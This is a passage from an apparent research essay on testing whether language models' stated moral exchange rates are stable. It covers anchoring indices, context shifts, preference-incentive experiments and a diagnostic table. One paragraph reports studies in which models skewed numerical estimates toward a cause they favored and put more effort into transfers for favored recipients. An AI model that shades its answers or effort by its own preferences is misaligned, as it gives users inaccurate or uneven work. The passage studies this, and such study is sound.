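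The ratios were less stable in two of the other experiments. When groups bid against each other in an auction, the average bid for 60 seconds was 2.8 times the bid for 10 seconds after a low anchor and 4.5 times after a high one. In an experiment with longer noises, the average price for 600 seconds was 1.9 times the price for 100 seconds when the durations were presented in increasing order, and 2.6 times when they were presented in decreasing order. These ratios of group averages are rough, but they suggest that the relative sizes of valuations can also depend on how the questions begin.

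In the experiment closest to a moral ratio, participants compared an unpleasant drink with the noise, without using money. One group first considered whether they would prefer a medium drink to one minute of noise, and the other considered three minutes. On average, the first group would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid a drink, and the second would put up with 162 seconds. Both groups accepted more noise to avoid larger drinks. If an anchor doubles the value of every drink relative to every noise, a matrix that includes both will be just as consistent as before. A model's exchange rate between injuries and deaths could be arbitrary in the same way, even with a consistency ratio (CR) of zero.

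Ariely and his co-authors suggest that people's first answer in an area is partly arbitrary and that they then make later answers fit it. Someone who remembers every choice and accepts transitivity will never violate it, whatever the first choice was. A model may do the same when it writes a whole matrix in one response. But fitting later answers to earlier ones can't explain agreement between conversations that share no memory, unless the same anchor appears in all of them.

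The anchors didn't change how participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. So the participants may have had a stable view of how bad the noise was without having a stable price for it. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was even good or bad, including after they had tried it.

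### An anchor test for ratios

A researcher can look for this directly by planting an anchor. In some conversations, the prompt first asks whether preventing a case of blindness is more or less than 2 times as valuable as preventing a broken leg. In others, it asks about 50 times. The model then gives its own ratio. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a suitable measure for factual estimates:

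$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{answer after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{answer after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}.$$

The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the answer moves in full proportion to it. In the blindness example, average answers of 4 and 10 would give an index of 0.28. The averages from the experiments on people give about 0.25 for the price of the noise and 0.62 for the trade between noise and drink.

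The same study compares irrelevant anchors with informative ones. Only movement toward an irrelevant anchor, such as a ratio from a random number generator, counts as evidence of shallowness, because a model could reasonably move toward a ratio that the prompt attributes to a panel of doctors.

Even then, the index may measure confidence more than depth. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which confident models resisted anchors even when their original answers were wrong, while unsure models followed anchors even when their original answers were accurate. More reasoning may not help either. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), no amount of it reduced anchoring. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring slightly on all five test items, but the effect was just short of statistical significance.

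Anchors can also get into a study by accident, for example if the instructions say "answer with a number, such as 10". Suppose this pulls every logged ratio a fraction *a* of the way toward log 10. If the model's underlying ratios are consistent, its answers will be

$$l'_{ij} = (1-a)\,l_{ij} + a\log 10.$$

The extra term gives every triangle the same discrepancy, as a bias toward whichever item comes first does. Here the discrepancy is $a\log 10$, which is a factor of 1.6 when *a* is 0.2. An anchor on the ratios therefore shows up as an inconsistency in the matrix, unlike an anchor on prices. Asking in both directions and averaging removes the discrepancy, but the ratios remain compressed.

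### Exchange rates in five contexts

*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, from June 2026, tested whether a model's exchange rates between outcomes stay the same when its task changes. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between pairs of 50 outcomes, such as averting one death in South Asia or receiving $1 million. They chose both with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. Each model made 122,500 choices. The researchers fitted utilities for each context, with "no change" fixed at zero, and divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate.

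The broad order hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates shifted. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the models. This ratio was 1.69 for the small Llama model and 3.68 for Claude. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Some rankings still changed considerably. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above averting one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

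A life is worth the same whether a text is an essay or a video script, so these exchange rates look shallow by the definition above. At least three other explanations could account for part of the shift.

Some of the variation in exchange rates across contexts could be estimation error. The study controls for wording and temperature only in a separate task about countries, where changing the context had a much larger effect than lightly rewording the prompt. For exchange rates, the ratio of the highest to the lowest of five estimates will exceed 1 even if the context has no effect. If each estimate typically varies by a factor of 1.5, that ratio would be about 2.5. Exchange rates also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why 5% of the pairs shifted more than 38-fold on average.

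Another possible explanation is that the models were writing for an audience. A school essay may call for a certain conclusion whatever its writer thinks, and the researchers say they did not separate changes in preference from guesses about what the user expected. Reasoning within the task may strengthen this effect. When Qwen3-30B had to choose without reasoning, its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36. A researcher could test this explanation by asking the model to write the essay and then, in the same conversation, give its own judgment of the ratio. If that judgment stays the same across tasks, the task changed what the model wrote without changing its preferences.

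A third possible explanation for the shifts is vagueness. If a model accepts any ratio from 0.8 to 2, its answer can change by a factor of 2.5 without contradiction. The study didn't collect ranges, so we can't tell how many of the shifts stayed within one. It does show that an exchange rate measured with a question asked on its own may not hold when the model is doing something else.

### Preferences that don't work as incentives

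The second half of the definition concerns behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Many of these choices were easy to predict because the outcomes differed in how many lives they saved, and the models nearly always preferred saving more. For policies, which had no such numbers, the utilities predicted 92.1% of choices.

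The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. In the prompt's scenario, each text was entered in a competition, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes.

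If the preferences worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have been better. They won 51.2% of the non-tied comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. Adding an explicit demand for effort produced the winning text 76.8% of the time, so the models were not already doing their best. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the winning text 61.2% of the time. Texts written to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no sponsor, which shows that the models did not ignore the sponsor entirely. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are not evidence of motives.

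That conclusion may be too strong. A model with stable preferences would produce the same result if it also had a firm habit of serving the user equally well, just as a good translator works equally well whichever charity receives the fee. This explanation would also fit the poorer work for harmful causes, because developers train models to withhold help in such cases. A fairer test would give the model a choice that leaves the user no worse off, such as how to divide a fixed amount of effort between two equally useful tasks that fund different outcomes. If the model still ignored its stated preferences, a habit of equal service would no longer explain the result.

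Other research has found that some of models' behavior does follow their values. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had agreed to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted toward the side that favored the good cause. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. So a norm of serving the user equally doesn't always override models' values, though the giraffe test compared good causes with bad ones, a sharper contrast than most in the writing contest.

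A mismatch with behavior can also mean that the original questions measured the wrong thing. In the resource games that Abels and colleagues used, standard preference tests did not reliably predict a model's choices, but preferences fitted to its choices in one game did help predict its choices in others. The models were consistent in some ways that the preference tests may have missed.

### Matching patterns to tests

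Most inconsistencies in a ratio matrix have at least one possible explanation other than shallow values. For each pattern, the table lists the explanation to consider first, the main alternative and a way to tell them apart. The entries are based on the evidence so far, and nobody seems to have validated them as a set on language models.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Rival reading | Test that separates them |
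|---|---|---|---|
| The preference reverses with presentation order | Shallow value: position decides the answer | A near-tie that the model breaks by position | Make one side clearly larger. A near-tie gives way, but a strong position habit persists |
| Conflicts occur only among near-equal items | Vague value | Rounding to favored numbers | Ask for ranges, and see whether one scale fits them |
| Large ratios pile up at the top of the scale | The scale is capped | The model can't tell large ratios apart | Ask again with no upper limit |
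| One answer is far from the rest | A misread question | A real exception, such as an absolute priority | Repeat with new wordings, then offer trades near the outlying ratio |
| Formats disagree | Shallow value: the answer depends on the type of question | The same values on a stretched scale | Fit one stretching factor and examine the remaining errors |
| Ratios shift with context | Shallow value, if the context is irrelevant | The context changes the facts or the intended audience | State all the facts and ask for the model's own judgment in each context |
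| The model refuses to give a ratio | A priority or comparison that has no number | A habit of avoiding sensitive questions | Offer easy choices, then increasingly extreme trades |

Order effects are worth checking first because the check is easy to do and they can mimic other patterns. In the tests by Wasson and colleagues, for example, a model that kept picking the same numbered position appeared to have a firm moral ranking. Refusals need the most careful interpretation. A model may refuse to give the number of broken legs that equals a death but still choose the death in every trade, which is a stable view. If it refuses those choices too, the refusals reveal nothing about its values.

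### An audit of two models

In an invented example, a researcher asks two models to compare preventing one case of deafness (X) with preventing the loss of one hand (Y). The first model gives X/Y as 1.3 when the question names X first and 1.1 when it names Y first. The second gives 3 and 0.4. The geometric means are about 1.2 and 1.1, so a study that saved only the averages would report that both models slightly favor preventing deafness.

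The researcher first repeats the comparison in 100 conversations for each order. If single answers vary by a typical factor of 1.35, the difference between two logged averages has a standard error of about 0.04. The first model's gap between orders is 0.17 on this log scale, or four standard errors, and the second's is 2.0, or 47 standard errors. Noise explains neither gap, so the researcher has to distinguish the models by the size of the gap rather than its statistical significance. The first model's gap is smaller than its ordinary variation from one conversation to the next, while the second's is nearly seven times its own variation.

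In the range test, the first model accepts ratios from 0.8 to 2 in both orders, and both of its exact answers fall within that range. The second model accepts 2 to 5 when X comes first and 0.25 to 0.6 when Y comes first. These ranges don't overlap, and both would have to extend by a factor of 1.8 to meet.

The second model might just be bad at ratio questions, so the researcher builds a control matrix from facts with known ratios. *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) applies the same idea to models that value a necklace from photographs. The researchers knew the necklace's price from the receipt, so they could separate the effect of the photo's setting from a general tendency to overestimate. In the audit, the control uses river lengths and town populations, with pairs whose true ratio is about 1.2. It includes obscure towns because anchoring depends on confidence, and a model may be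 no surer about deafness than about a town it has barely read about.

The first model answers about 1.2 for the facts in either order. The second model does the same for the famous rivers, but for the obscure towns it answers 1.5 in one order and 0.9 in the other. Uncertainty therefore makes it sensitive to order even when there is a correct answer. But those two answers differ by a factor of only 1.7, while its answers for the injuries differ by a factor of 7.5, so this kind of uncertainty explains only part of the inconsistency about injuries. If the second model had also given 3 and 0.4 for the rivers, the researcher could have concluded only that the question format doesn't work for it.

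Finally, the researcher asks in new conversations whether a health program should prevent two cases of deafness or the loss of five hands. If value grows in proportion to number, any ratio of deafness to hand loss below 2.5 favors saving the hands. The first model's range ends at 2, so it should clearly choose the hands, and it does in 95% of conversations in either order. The second model mostly chooses whichever option comes first. A near-tie can't explain this if the model's ratio is really its average of 1.1, because five hands would then be worth more than twice as much as two cases of deafness.

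Asking the models to explain their answers would add less. The second model could justify a 3 by citing the loss of conversation and a 0.4 by citing the loss of manual work. As the necklace study notes, such reports show the reasons a model gives, not the ones it relied on. These explanations do suggest another check, listing both effects in every prompt. If the answers stay near 3 and 0.4, the order isn't changing them just by making the model consider different effects.

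The first model's value is vague and is fairly summarized as a range of 0.8 to 2 with a small order effect. The second model's ratio is shallow, so 1.1 should not appear in a table of its values. But the second model may still have firmer views about extreme trade-offs. If it always prevents the loss of twenty hands rather than two cases of deafness, and ten cases of deafness rather than the loss of one hand, its choices support a ratio between 0.1 and 10.

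### Can answers alone show that a value is shallow?

One could object that "shallow" is a judgment about minds. A person may give confused answers about something they care about deeply, and a model could give steady answers without having anything that deserves to be called a value. Many explanations are compatible with a given set of answers and choices, including the second model's reversals.

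The objection is right about the stronger uses of the word. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that utility questions do not reveal "desires" like those that motivate animals, and that the feelings that accompany such desires may be missing too. Their results show that one kind of incentive didn't improve one kind of work, but they can't establish what, if anything, the models want or feel. The students' prices for an unpleasant noise were also shallow by this section's definition, but nobody would infer that the students had no feelings about the noise.

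The definition describes only how answers change when a researcher changes the question, much as "brittle" describes how glass behaves under stress. Applying it requires no theory of minds, but it does require a judgment, open to dispute, about which changes are irrelevant to worth. It is also easier to show that a value is shallow than that it isn't. A large reversal when the presentation order changes, backed by controls, is good evidence that a stated ratio is shallow. A ratio that passes every test could still prove shallow in another context or another kind of behavior.

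Evidence from inside a model could strengthen either verdict. Mazeika and colleagues could partly predict utilities from the internal activity of larger models, which suggests that some of the order exists before the model writes its answer. A researcher could check whether the internal estimate for deafness stays the same when changing the question order reverses the stated ratio. If it did, the inconsistency would come from how the model turns the estimate into an answer, and it would be wrong to call the value itself shallow.
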